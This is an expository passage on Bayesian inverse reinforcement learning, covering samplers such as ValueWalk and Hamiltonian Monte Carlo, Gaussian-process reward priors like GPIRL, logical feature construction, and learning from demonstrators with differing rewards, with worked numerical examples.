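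*Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, 2013) describes a test on a 15 × 15 grid with five rooms. A demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 50 steps, taking the optimal action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The error was the number of these 5,000 actions that disagreed with the optimal policy for the current reward. The original sampler settled at about 500 disagreements after some 600 iterations. Cooling alone reached the same level about three times faster. Adding the kernel made the sampler about ten times faster and roughly halved the disagreements. This is close to the lowest count one could expect, since the random actions alone would cause about 190.

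The kernel alone does not change the distribution that the walk targets, because the chance of picking a state does not depend on the current reward. Given enough time, even rarely chosen states would be sampled correctly from the posterior, but the time needed can be impractically long. With Michini's narrow kernel, a state one cell away from a single demonstrated state has a similarity of $e^{-50}$, so its reward effectively never changes. Cooling does change the target. Michini's schedule starts by raising the posterior to the 25th power, as if the learner had seen every demonstration 25 times and raised its prior to the same power.

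This finds one good reward function faster but distorts the posterior. When the demonstrations give no information about a faraway room, its reward should vary across samples as widely as the prior allows. A correct sampler therefore produces the variation that Michini and How set out to stop. The faster version would misrepresent the uncertainty that a learner might use, for instance, to decide when to ask for another demonstration. Neither change removes the planning that each new policy requires, which Bajgar and colleagues later avoided in ValueWalk by sampling Q-values instead of rewards.

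## ValueWalk, which samples values instead of rewards

ValueWalk, the 2024 algorithm by Bajgar and colleagues, reverses PolicyWalk's order of calculation. It proposes Q-values and then works out which reward they imply.

### From Q-values to a reward in one step

Moving the last term of the Bellman equation to the other side gives the reward directly:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

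Suppose an action has a Q-value of 10 and always leads to a state where the best action has a Q-value of 8. With γ = 0.9, the first action's reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. To compute the Q-value from the reward instead, the learner would have to plan, because the 8 depends on later rewards and the best actions in later states.

Any table of Q-values the sampler proposes is valid, because in a discounted MDP every table of numbers is the optimal Q-table for exactly one reward function, and each reward function has exactly one optimal Q-table. Bajgar and colleagues point this out in their later paper on variational inference.

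This correspondence requires as many rewards as values. If the reward depends only on the state, a task with 9 states and 4 actions has 9 rewards but 36 Q-values, and most tables of Q-values would imply a reward that varies with the action, so ValueWalk samples the 9 state values instead. The value of a state is the Q-value of its best action. A reward built from a few feature weights is harder, because there is no equally small set of values to sample. That may be why *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used ValueWalk where every state had its own random reward, but PolicyWalk in a more structured environment.

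### The algorithm

Each step of ValueWalk works as follows:

1. Propose a new table of Q-values.
2. Find the best action in each state according to the table. Together with the transition probabilities, these actions give a matrix P. Its entries are the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next, if the agent takes the best action in the state it reaches.
3. Compute all the rewards at once as R = (I − γP)Q, where I is the identity matrix. This is the equation above in matrix form.
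4. Evaluate the prior at R and multiply it by the determinant det(I − γP).
5. Compute the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations from the proposed Q-values.
6. Multiply the results of steps 4 and 5, and use the product to accept or reject the Q-values and their reward together.

The determinant is needed because the prior describes rewards while the walk moves through Q-values. Suppose a task has one state, and the agent can either stay in it or leave and end the task. If staying is best and γ = 0.9, the reward for staying is Q − 0.9Q, a tenth of its Q-value. A range of rewards 1 unit wide then corresponds to a range of Q-values 10 units wide, so the density has to be multiplied by 0.1, which is the determinant. If leaving is best, the reward for staying changes one for one with its Q-value, and the determinant is 1. Without this correction, the sampler would give rewards that favour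 staying ten times too much weight compared with rewards that favour leaving.

Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless found that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference to their samples. This makes sense if the demonstrations leave little doubt about the best actions. The determinant depends only on the policy, so it stays constant while the best actions stay the same, and a constant factor cancels in the acceptance rule. Leaving it out is less safe when there are few demonstrations and the best actions are in doubt. Computing the determinant takes about as much work as evaluating one policy, so Bajgar and colleagues suggest storing it and recomputing it only when a best action changes.

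They also prove that if the walk over Q-values satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the long run it moves between any two regions equally often in each direction, then so does the accompanying walk over rewards. Given enough samples, the rewards therefore follow the posterior, but the theorem doesn't give the number needed.

The method also works when the transition probabilities are unknown. The sampler then proposes them along with the Q-values, and they have their own prior. The transition terms, which otherwise cancel, stay in the likelihood.

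### What the sampler gains from gradients

Since ValueWalk scores a proposal with a short formula, it can also compute the gradient, the rate at which the log posterior changes with each Q-value. The maximum in the Bellman equation is a small problem for this because it has a kink wherever two actions tie. Bajgar and colleagues replace it with a weighted average that favours the better actions. If the next state's actions are worth 8 and 7, a very soft average gives 7.73, which would change the reward in the earlier example from 2.8 to 3.04. A sharper average brings the error close to zero. The determinant in step 4 is exact only for the true maximum, so the smoothing makes the correction approximate too.

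Gradients make it possible to use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that takes much longer steps than a random walk. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the current table of Q-values, and the height of the surface is minus the log posterior, so the most probable tables lie in the valleys. The gradient is the slope of the surface, which steers the puck. Each iteration pushes the puck in a random direction, lets it slide for a while, and proposes the point where it ends up.

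The sampler accepts the proposal with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H is the puck's total energy, meaning its height plus its energy of motion. A perfectly simulated slide would conserve energy, so the sampler would always accept. But the sampler simulates the slide in short "leapfrog" steps, which introduce small errors. In one of Neal's examples, the energy rises by 0.41 over 25 steps, giving an acceptance probability of 0.66.

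The puck travels farther than a random walk because it keeps going in the same direction. After n steps it has moved a distance proportional to n, while a random walk has typically moved a distance proportional to √n. Neal considers a distribution ten times as wide in one direction as in the other, where the narrow direction limits the size of each step. A random walk needs about 100 accepted moves to cross the wide direction, while the puck needs about 10 steps. Reward posteriors probably have this stretched shape, because demonstrations can determine the gaps between Q-values precisely while leaving their overall level to the prior.

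HMC's advantage over a random walk grows with the number of variables $d$. Beskos, Pillai and colleagues proved in *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (2010) that for independent, identically distributed variables, the number of leapfrog steps needed to cross the distribution grows only as $d^{1/4}$. According to *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024), a random walk's steps have to shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it needs a number of steps proportional to $d$. With 16 times as many variables, HMC therefore needs twice as many steps and a random walk needs 16 times as many.

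Ramachandran and Amir expected reward posteriors to have separate peaks. Neal notes that HMC is as likely to get stuck at one peak as other methods that move locally.

### Speed and accuracy on gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues first tested ValueWalk on a 3 × 3 grid. The demonstrator starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right corner, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The cell between them has a reward of −30, so the demonstrator goes around it. The learner received 50 steps of behaviour and used a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for each cell's reward.

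ValueWalk and PolicyWalk should sample from the same posterior, and statistical tests found no significant difference between their samples for any of the nine rewards. The tests compared one reward at a time, so they could have missed differences in how the rewards vary together. The comparison used a million samples from PolicyWalk and a thousand from ValueWalk, because successive PolicyWalk samples are much more alike than successive ValueWalk samples.

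To compare speeds fairly, Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, where the number of effective samples is the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. They also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC but still plans for each reward, to separate the improvement due to HMC from the improvement due to avoiding that planning.

| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
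|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk nearly three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. At this size, adding HMC to PolicyWalk makes it about 13 times faster, and sampling values instead of rewards makes it another 24 times faster. With 9 states, HMC hardly helps, and almost all of the improvement comes from sampling values. ValueWalk's time barely rises between 36 and 144 states, but it must eventually rise faster, because the matrices in steps 2 to 4 grow with the number of states.

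The posterior was concentrated near the true reward in most cells, but in the goal cell it covered both positive and mildly negative rewards. A demonstrator might head for the goal because its reward is positive, or because reaching it ends an unpleasant task. Suppose every other cell gives −1 per step and γ = 0.9. Staying on the grid forever gives a return of −10. Moving from a neighbouring cell to a goal with a reward of −3 gives a return of −1 − 0.9 × 3 = −3.7, so the demonstrator would still go there.

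This explanation works only if the other rewards are negative too, and in the samples the goal's reward was negative only when the others were. Separate ranges for each cell would hide this connection. They would also hide that in nearly every sample the obstacle had a lower reward than the two cells below it, which explains the detour.

### Continuous control tasks

A table of Q-values is impossible when the states are continuous, so Bajgar and colleagues compute Q-values with a small neural network and sample the network's weights with HMC. For each proposed set of weights, they compute the implied rewards at a chosen set of states and actions and evaluate the prior on those rewards. The prior is a Gaussian process, which makes similar states likely to have similar rewards.

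This version is less exact. The number of weights generally differs from the number of rewards, so there is no determinant to correct for the change of variables. The algorithm omits the correction, so the effective prior on rewards is not quite the one the learner specified. In these experiments the learner also had only recorded demonstrations and no simulator. Instead of averaging over possible next states, it used the single next state it had seen after each action, which is exact only if the environment is deterministic. Without a model of the environment, the learner also gets no evidence about the reward of an obstacle that the demonstrator always avoids.

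The experiments used three standard tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) and Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft). The learner received 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstrations and chose the action with the highest median Q-value across its samples. The main comparison was with AVRIL, a variational method by Chan and van der Schaar that fits a simple distribution to the reward posterior. Both methods came close to the demonstrator's performance with 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer to do so.

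Bajgar and colleagues think ValueWalk did better because it tracks uncertainty about Q-values, while AVRIL learns a single estimate of them. As evidence, they show that ValueWalk's predictions on 100 held-out demonstrations became more accurate and more confident with more data. AVRIL's accuracy improved consistently only on Lunar Lander, and its predictions tended to become less confident. ValueWalk's networks were smaller than AVRIL's, which might have helped it avoid overfitting, but AVRIL did no better with networks of the same size. The two methods also used different priors, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of tracking uncertainty.

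ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train on these tasks, mostly on a GPU, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. The Lunar Lander network had only two layers of 24 units and fewer than 1,000 weights, so sampling the weights of a large network this way would take a great deal of computation. The trained policy needs less than a millisecond per action. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using ValueWalk as a reference for checking faster approximations, and later used it that way themselves.

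### Planning in advance and interpolating

In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) removed planning from the sampling loop differently. They drew a set of reward functions in advance, found the optimal policy for each, and recorded demonstrations from these policies. To score a new reward, they looked at how demonstrators with similar rewards behaved.

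The estimated probability of the demonstrator being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ is a weighted average over the recorded steps $(s_j,a_j)$, each labelled with the reward $R_j$ that produced it:

$$\hat p(s,a\mid R)=\sum_j w_j(R)\,K\!\left(\frac{d_s\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)}{h}\right),\qquad w_j(R)=\frac{K'\big(d_r(R,R_j)/h'\big)}{\sum_l K'\big(d_r(R,R_l)/h'\big)}$$

Here $d_s$ and $d_r$ are distances, and $K$ and $K'$ are kernels that shrink as the distance grows, at rates set by the bandwidths $h$ and $h'$. Suppose there are two recorded rewards, at distances 0.1 and 0.3 from the new one, with the same number of steps each. With $h'=0.2$ and the kernel $e^{-x^2}$, the nearer reward gets 88% of the weight and the other gets 12%. If the observed state and action make up 30% of the steps under the nearer reward and 5% under the other, and only exact matches count, the estimate is 27%.

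Mandyam and colleagues also object that earlier Bayesian methods use Q-values in place of a true likelihood, and so lack guarantees about their posteriors. The objection applies to the version of the formula without its denominator, as in Ramachandran and Amir's proof. But the full Boltzmann formula gives a proper probability distribution over actions, so ValueWalk has a true likelihood. Mandyam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and recorded data, their own method's posterior concentrates on rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true reward, but they do not show how fast this happens.

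On a 4 × 4 grid, their method achieved lower regret than PolicyWalk with fewer rounds of planning, although they acknowledge that PolicyWalk had too few samples in this comparison. On a 5 × 5 grid, with 25 unknown rewards, the highest estimated reward was in the correct corner, but some of the others were clearly wrong. They did not try to infer 100 separate rewards on a 10 × 10 grid because they did not expect the method to work with that many.

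The recorded rewards have to cover the whole space of possible rewards, which is hard when there are many states. If each of N states has a reward between 0 and 1, it takes $2^N$ recorded reward functions to guarantee that one is within 0.25 of any proposal in every state. That is 16 for a 2 × 2 grid, about 34 million for a 5 × 5 grid and about $10^{30}$ for a 10 × 10 grid. With far fewer, the learner has to use either a wide bandwidth, which averages over demonstrators who wanted different things, or a narrow one, which relies on the few nearest rewards. Mandyam and colleagues found that the posterior can change substantially with the bandwidths, especially $h'$.

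Their solution is to describe the reward with a few weights. On the 10 × 10 grid, they made the reward a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, and ValueWalk recovered the signs and relative sizes of both weights. They also tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment, using three features that a neural network had extracted from 46 patient measurements and the treatment chosen. ValueWalk's average regret was lower than AVRIL's for four of the five sets of true weights, but most of the differences were much smaller than the variation between samples.

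## Gaussian-process rewards that generalise across states

Mandyam and colleagues could handle a 10 × 10 grid only by describing its reward with two weights instead of 100 separate numbers. Every method runs into this problem in a large environment, because most states never appear in the demonstrations. For example, 16 demonstrations of 8 steps each on a 32 × 32 grid cover at most 128 of the 1,024 cells. If the prior treats each cell's reward as independent, what the learner infers about the visited cells doesn't carry over to the rest. The only evidence about the unvisited cells is that the demonstrator didn't head there, which is usually weak evidence. On a new map, the learner has no evidence about any cell and has to rely on its prior.

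The usual remedy is to describe each state by features and make the reward a weighted sum of them. But many simple preferences aren't weighted sums. Suppose a demonstrator dislikes cells near a red object, unless there is also a blue object nearby, in which case she likes them:

| Near red | Near blue | True reward | Weighted sum that fits the first three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
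| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | −1 | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | −1 |

The first three rows determine both weights and the constant, which together give the wrong sign in the last row. A designer could add a feature for "near both", but would have to know in advance that this combination matters. With 128 yes-or-no features, there are 8,128 pairs to choose from.

Linear rewards can also make the learner overconfident. With one feature, knowing the reward at two of its values determines the whole line, so the learner becomes certain about the reward at every other value, however far away. The University of Edinburgh's *Gaussian Processes and Kernels* calls such a linear model a "degenerate (boring)" Gaussian process.

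### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The standard definition is a possibly infinite set of random variables, any finite subset of which has a joint Gaussian distribution (Rasmussen and Williams, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, 2006, cited in Broderick, 2026). Here the random variables are the rewards of all possible states. To specify the process, the learner needs only a mean for each reward, often zero, and a covariance for each pair of rewards. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance of the rewards at two states from their features $x$ and $x'$.

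The most common kernel is the squared exponential:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The variance σ² sets how large the rewards typically are, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two feature values must be before their rewards are nearly unrelated. With ℓ = 1, a function drawn from this process rises through its mean about once every 6.3 units on average, and doubling ℓ doubles that distance.

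Suppose σ² = 1, ℓ = 1 and the prior mean is zero, and the learner finds out that the reward is 1 at feature value 0. The covariance between the rewards at 0 and 1 is $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61. The reward at feature value 1 therefore has a mean of 0.61 × 1 = 0.61, and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.61² = 0.63. At feature value 3 the covariance is only 0.01, so the mean is close to zero and the variance close to 1.

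For several known rewards $r$ at feature values $X$, the same calculation uses matrices. Write $K$ for the covariances among the known rewards and $k_*$ for their covariances with the reward at a new state $x_*$:

$$\text{mean}=k_*^{\top}K^{-1}r,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}K^{-1}k_*$$

Ordinary regression uses measured values of the function. IRL has only observed actions, so it has to infer the rewards and extend them to other states at the same time.

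### How GPIRL learns a reward and its kernel

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined a Gaussian-process prior with a model of a fallible demonstrator. Their algorithm, GPIRL, gives each feature its own relevance weight λ:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma^2\exp\left(-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-x'_j)^2\right)$$

A weight of zero removes a feature from the comparison. Suppose two cells differ by 2 in their distance to the nearest red object and by 5 in their distance to the nearest green object. If red has a weight of 0.25 and green has a weight of zero, the correlation between the two cells' rewards is 0.61. If green also has a weight of 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.03. A learner that infers that green is irrelevant can therefore generalise much further from the same data.

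GPIRL models the demonstrator with the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, in a form that assigns a probability to each action. It looks like the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, except that the value of the next state is $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s',a)}$ instead of the largest Q-value. If the next state has two actions with Q-values of 1 and 1.8, its value is 2.17 instead of 1.8. The log-likelihood has a gradient with respect to the rewards, which GPIRL can use for optimisation.

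Inferring every state's reward directly would require inverting a matrix with a row for each state, and the computation grows as the cube of the number of states. Levine and colleagues instead choose a smaller set of inducing points, which are feature values where the algorithm learns a reward explicitly. They calculate the rewards of the other states using the formula for the Gaussian-process mean. Halving the number of inducing points reduces the computation for the inversion by a factor of eight. In the experiments, they used every state that the demonstrator visited as an inducing point, and added random states until the set reached a chosen size.

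With $u$ for the rewards at the inducing points and θ for the kernel's parameters, GPIRL maximises

$$\log P(D\mid r)-\tfrac12u^{\top}K_{uu}^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|+\log P(\theta),\qquad r=K_{ru}K_{uu}^{-1}u$$

where $K_{uu}$ holds the covariances among the inducing rewards and $K_{ru}$ their covariances with the rewards of all the states. The first term measures how well the rewards explain the demonstrations. The second penalises rewards that differ between states the kernel treats as similar. The third favours simple kernels, since a kernel under which rewards can vary in many independent ways has a larger determinant. The last term is a prior that pushes relevance weights towards zero.

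Each iteration proceeds as follows:

1. Compute $K_{uu}$ and $K_{ru}$ from the current kernel parameters.
2. Extend the inducing rewards to all states.
3. Plan with these rewards to get the action probabilities.
4. Compute the gradient of the objective and adjust $u$ and θ together.

The objective can have several local maxima. For one of their kernels, Levine and colleagues had to restart the optimiser from random points to find a good solution consistently.

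### How Bayesian GPIRL is

GPIRL has a prior and a likelihood, but it reduces nearly everything to a single value:

| Quantity | What GPIRL does with it |
|---|---|
| Positions of the inducing points | Fixes them before learning |
| Rewards at the inducing points | Finds the most probable values, jointly with the kernel |
| Kernel variance and relevance weights | Finds the most probable values, jointly with the rewards |
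| Other rewards, given the inducing rewards | Keeps the Gaussian's mean and sets its variance to zero |
| Rewards on a new map | Uses the mean and ignores the variance |

GPIRL is a MAP method like Choi and Kim's earlier one, so it does not return a posterior over rewards. It partly learns its prior from the same data it uses to estimate the reward.

Maximising over rewards and kernel together creates a problem that averaging over the rewards would avoid. For a single inducing point with a reward of zero, the prior density is 0.4 when σ = 1 and 40 when σ = 0.01, and it grows without limit as σ shrinks. The demonstrations have some positive probability even if all rewards are zero, so maximisation would push every reward to zero whatever the demonstrator did. Levine and colleagues therefore include a further penalty in $\log P(\theta)$, equal to half the sum of the squared entries of $K_{uu}^{-1}$.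 For one inducing point this is $1/(2\sigma^4)$, which soon outweighs the gain in log density as σ shrinks.

Levine and colleagues suggest using the variance of the Gaussian process to plan cautiously in unfamiliar states or to request more demonstrations there. But the variance formula assumes the inducing rewards are known exactly. If the reward at feature value 0 in the earlier example had a variance of 0.5, the variance at feature value 1 would be 0.82 instead of 0.63. The error would be worst at the randomly added inducing points, where the formula gives a variance of about zero even though the demonstrator may never have been near them. A usable measure of uncertainty would also need a distribution over the inducing rewards.

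*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) describes a related method that represents demonstrations as graphs of preferences between actions. It too estimates the most probable reward.

### Objectworld and highway driving

Levine and colleagues introduced a test called objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects in random places. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The true reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of one outer colour and within 2 cells of another, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere, as in the table of red and blue objects. The features were the distances to the nearest object of each colour, given either as numbers or as yes-or-no thresholds. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction.

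They measured the return lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one, both on the training map and on four new random maps. The main baselines were maximum entropy IRL with linear rewards, the same method with a prior favouring few features, and their earlier algorithm, FIRL. FIRL builds features from logical combinations but assumes an optimal demonstrator. The learner received 4 to 128 demonstrations of 8 steps each.

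With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's reward consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward, while the baselines did worse at every number of demonstrations. With 32 demonstrations, it kept this performance as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. At 12 colours, only two of the 24 distances affect the reward.

The highway task had three lanes of slower traffic. The demonstrator drove as fast as possible but avoided going more than twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. Levine and colleagues gave the learner 2 to 64 simulated demonstrations of 32 steps and, in a separate test, 2 to 16 human demonstrations. On the training road, with yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the baselines, but on new roads it was much better. The baselines had found rewards that explained the driving on one road without depending on the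 right features. This is an example of the ambiguity described in the first section, where rewards that fit the same behaviour can disagree once conditions change.

GPIRL did about as well with human demonstrations as with simulated ones. The simulated demonstrators followed the model that GPIRL assumes, so this is evidence that the model also works with real human errors, at least in a simple driving game where people were following a policy chosen for them.

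Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they picked tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and that they would expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well given good linear features. The kernel also suited the tasks, because it fits rewards that jump at a threshold, as the true rewards did. For numerical features, they first passed each distance through an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness GPIRL learned. With a steep curve centred on 3, distances of 2.5 and 3.5 look very different, while 10 and 20 look the same.

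### Building features from logical rules

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) keeps the reward linear but also infers the features. A designer supplies yes-or-no "atomic" features, such as "within 3 cells of colour 1". The learner joins these, or their negations, with "and" to form composite features, and the reward is a weighted sum of the composites. In the red and blue example, weights of −1 on "near red" and 2 on "near red and near blue" reproduce the table exactly.

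Nobody knows beforehand how many composite features a task needs, so Choi and Kim use a prior that leaves the number open, the Indian buffet process. The name comes from a story about customers choosing from endless dishes. Atomic features are the customers and composite features are the dishes:

1. The first atomic feature starts a random number of composite features, on average α.
2. The $m$-th atomic feature joins each existing composite feature with probability $\zeta/m$, where ζ is the number of earlier atomic features already in it.
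3. It then starts some new ones of its own, on average $\alpha/m$.

The expected total is $\alpha(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M)$ for $M$ atomic features. With α = 1 and 128 atomic features this is about 5.4, so the prior favours short explanations without ruling out long ones. A fair coin decides whether each atomic feature appears negated, and another prior switches most atomic features off altogether. (The Dirichlet process, a similar prior for an unknown number of groups, appears in the next section.)

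Unlike GPIRL, this method samples from a posterior. Its MCMC algorithm samples the composite features and their weights together, using the usual Boltzmann likelihood with β fixed, and Choi and Kim average the resulting rewards. Sampling requires a lot of planning because each proposed change that alters the reward requires new Q-values. With 128 atomic and 4 composite features, one pass through all the variables can propose about 1,300 changes.

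On objectworld, the most probable sample contained 4 composite features, while FIRL built 21. The two most important features had weights of 8.6 for cells near both relevant colours and −11.5 for cells near only the first, which matches the true rule. The other two involved a third colour that had no effect on the true reward, and one of them had a weight of −7.3. This mistake is easy to spot because the features are readable, whereas in GPIRL it would be a small number among the relevance weights. The method performed as well as GPIRL when demonstrators acted optimally, better when they acted at random 20% of the time, and slightly worse on the highway task.

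Choi and Kim also predicted the routes of ten San Francisco taxis over 500 trips, on a network of 20,531 road segments. The scores are averages over trips held back from training:

| Method | Correct turns | Correct share of route distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, atomic features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Weights from simple feature counts | 83.8% | 43.4% |
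| MAP, atomic features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Composite features, posterior mean | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Composite features added less than two percentage points to the MAP method's score on either measure. Simple counting beat maximum entropy IRL, so the choice of features was not the main difference between these methods. Choi and Kim left out GPIRL because they found it hard to adapt to trips with different destinations.

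The learned reward penalised highways more than primary streets. Choi and Kim attribute this to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. The features described roads and turns but not trip length, so a learner planning with this reward might avoid highways on long drives too.

### What the kernel assumes

According to *The Kernel Cookbook*, the choice of kernel determines almost all of how a Gaussian process generalises. Small datasets provide little evidence about which kernel to choose. The learner described earlier knows that the reward is 1 at feature value 0. It predicts a reward of 0.01 at feature value 3 if the length scale is 1, and 0.61 if the length scale is 3. The known reward is equally probable under both length scales, so the learner cannot use it to choose between them. If the learner also finds a reward of 1 at feature value 1, the odds favour the longer length scale by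 only 2.7 to 1. Behaviour gives less information about rewards than the direct observations in this example.

Far from any data, the predicted reward returns to the prior mean, which is zero in GPIRL. If every familiar state has a negative reward, an unfamiliar state with a predicted reward of zero looks better than all of them. Demonstrators rarely visit the states they most want to avoid, so ordinary demonstrations may not correct this. Lee, Choi and Oh addressed the shortage of data about bad states with a Gaussian-process model that also learns from demonstrations of what not to do.

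Sometimes no setting of the kernel's parameters is right. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) presents a test called binaryworld, in which every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's nine features are the colours of the cells in the 3 × 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of those nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

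Any block with four blue cells has nine neighbours that differ from it in one cell. Five of these have a negative reward and four have a reward of zero, so none shares its reward. Relevance weights don't help, because all nine features matter equally. With a weight of 1 on each feature, the kernel gives a correlation of 0.61 between blocks that differ in one cell. It gives only 0.02 between two blocks that each have four blue cells but none in common, although their rewards are the same. GPIRL recovered the reward of some blocks it had seen, but the reward it inferred was too smooth and often wrong for the rest.

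Logical rules failed here as well. Wulfmeier and colleagues count 512 conjunctions, one for each possible block. Only 252 would be enough, since the reward is zero for the other 260 blocks. That is still far too many to learn from a few demonstrations.

### Deep Gaussian processes and neural networks

Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, responded by stacking two Gaussian processes. The first maps the original features to a few new ones, and the second maps those to a reward. Blocks with the same number of blue cells can then be close together in the new feature space, even if their original features differ. In plots of the learned features for binaryworld, states with equal rewards formed clusters.

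The posterior is harder to compute when both layers are unknown, so Jin and colleagues used a variational approximation. They used single values for the rewards at the inducing points and for each state's new features, and kept a Gaussian distribution only for the inducing values of the feature layer. In their objective, the demonstrations' likelihood depends on this Gaussian's mean but not its covariance, so the demonstrations can affect the covariance only through the kernel and noise parameters. Predictions on new maps again use point estimates. The extra layer makes the reward more flexible, but the method still provides no usable measure of uncertainty about the reward.

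On binaryworld, both Gaussian-process methods did well on the training map, but the deep version did much better on new maps. It also beat GPIRL on objectworld and came closest to the optimal policy on the highway task.

Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that takes a state's features and outputs its reward. In each training round, they plan with the current rewards and compare how often the demonstrator visited each state with the predicted frequency. The difference is the gradient for that state's reward, which they backpropagate to update the network's weights. On objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from fewer demonstrations, but the network caught up as the number grew. On binaryworld, the network was clearly better. A version with convolutional layers could work from the raw map of objects, without precomputed distances, but it needed more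 demonstrations.

The network's prediction time also doesn't depend on how many demonstrations it has seen. GPIRL takes longer to predict when the reward is complicated, because it compares each new state with every inducing point and a complicated reward needs many of them. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that a robot collecting data automatically can easily supply the extra demonstrations a network needs. When a person has to spend time on each demonstration, GPIRL's ability to learn from fewer of them matters more, provided that states with similar features have similar rewards.

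The network has no advantage in measuring uncertainty, since its training is also a form of MAP estimation. A Gaussian process lets a designer specify directly how rewards at different states should be related, which is hard to do through a prior on network weights. This is probably why Gaussian-process priors have stayed in use longer than GPIRL itself. The 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* still presents a Gaussian-process reward as the basic form of Bayesian IRL. Bajgar and colleagues combine such a prior with neural networks in their 2026 variational method, QVIRL. For the Atari games, they built the kernel by hand from comparisons of image patches and motion, and chose separate weights for Pong and Space Invaders.

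## Demonstrations from people who want different things

All the methods so far assume that every demonstration reflects the same reward function. But demonstrations often come from many people, and a single reward fitted to all the data may not describe what any of them wants.

Suppose half the drivers in a group like speed and the other half dislike it just as much. Each driver chooses between slow, medium and fast, valued at −1, 0 and 1, and the reward is a weight $w$ times this value. With β = 1, a driver with $w$ = 3 picks fast 95% of the time and medium 5% of the time, and a driver with $w$ = −3 picks slow and medium at those same rates. The single weight that best fits the pooled choices is 0, because the average choice is 0. A driver with that weight doesn't care about speed and picks medium a third of the time, about seven times as often as anyone in the group does.

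A posterior over a single reward doesn't solve this, because it assumes there is only one weight. With a flat prior and 100 evenly split choices, the posterior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Both true weights are about 24 standard deviations away, and more data would narrow the posterior further.

Fitting each person separately avoids the problem, but one person's demonstrations may provide little information about their reward. The learner would do better to pool data from people who want the same thing, if it could identify them.

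### A fixed number of reward functions

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that there are at most K reward functions and that each trajectory follows one of them. The learner knows neither the rewards nor which trajectory goes with which reward. It estimates both with expectation maximisation (EM), which starts from random rewards and repeats two steps:

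1. Compute the probability $z_{ij}$ that trajectory $i$ came from reward $j$, given the current rewards and the share $\rho_j$ of trajectories that follow each one:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{\rho_j\,p(\xi_i\mid R_j)}{\sum_l \rho_l\,p(\xi_i\mid R_l)}$$

2. Set each share $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$ over the trajectories. Then refit each reward to all the trajectories, counting trajectory $i$ with weight $z_{ij}$.

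Here $p(\xi_i\mid R_j)$ is the usual product of Boltzmann action probabilities. The method has no prior over rewards and finds one maximum-likelihood reward per group, so it is Bayesian only in how it assigns trajectories to groups.

The learner uses a new person's behaviour so far to compute the probability that they belong to each group. It then follows the optimal policy for the average of the groups' rewards, weighted by these probabilities. This is the mean-reward rule from the section on PolicyWalk, applied to a handful of rewards.

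Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the method on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. One simulated expert avoided the puddles on the way to the goal and the other ignored them. The learner received 12 trajectories and could sort them into five groups. It found two distinct policies and three copies, and it assigned the clear-cut trajectories correctly. One trajectory from the expert who ignored puddles could have come from either expert, and the learner gave a probability of 0.3 that it came from the one who avoided puddles.

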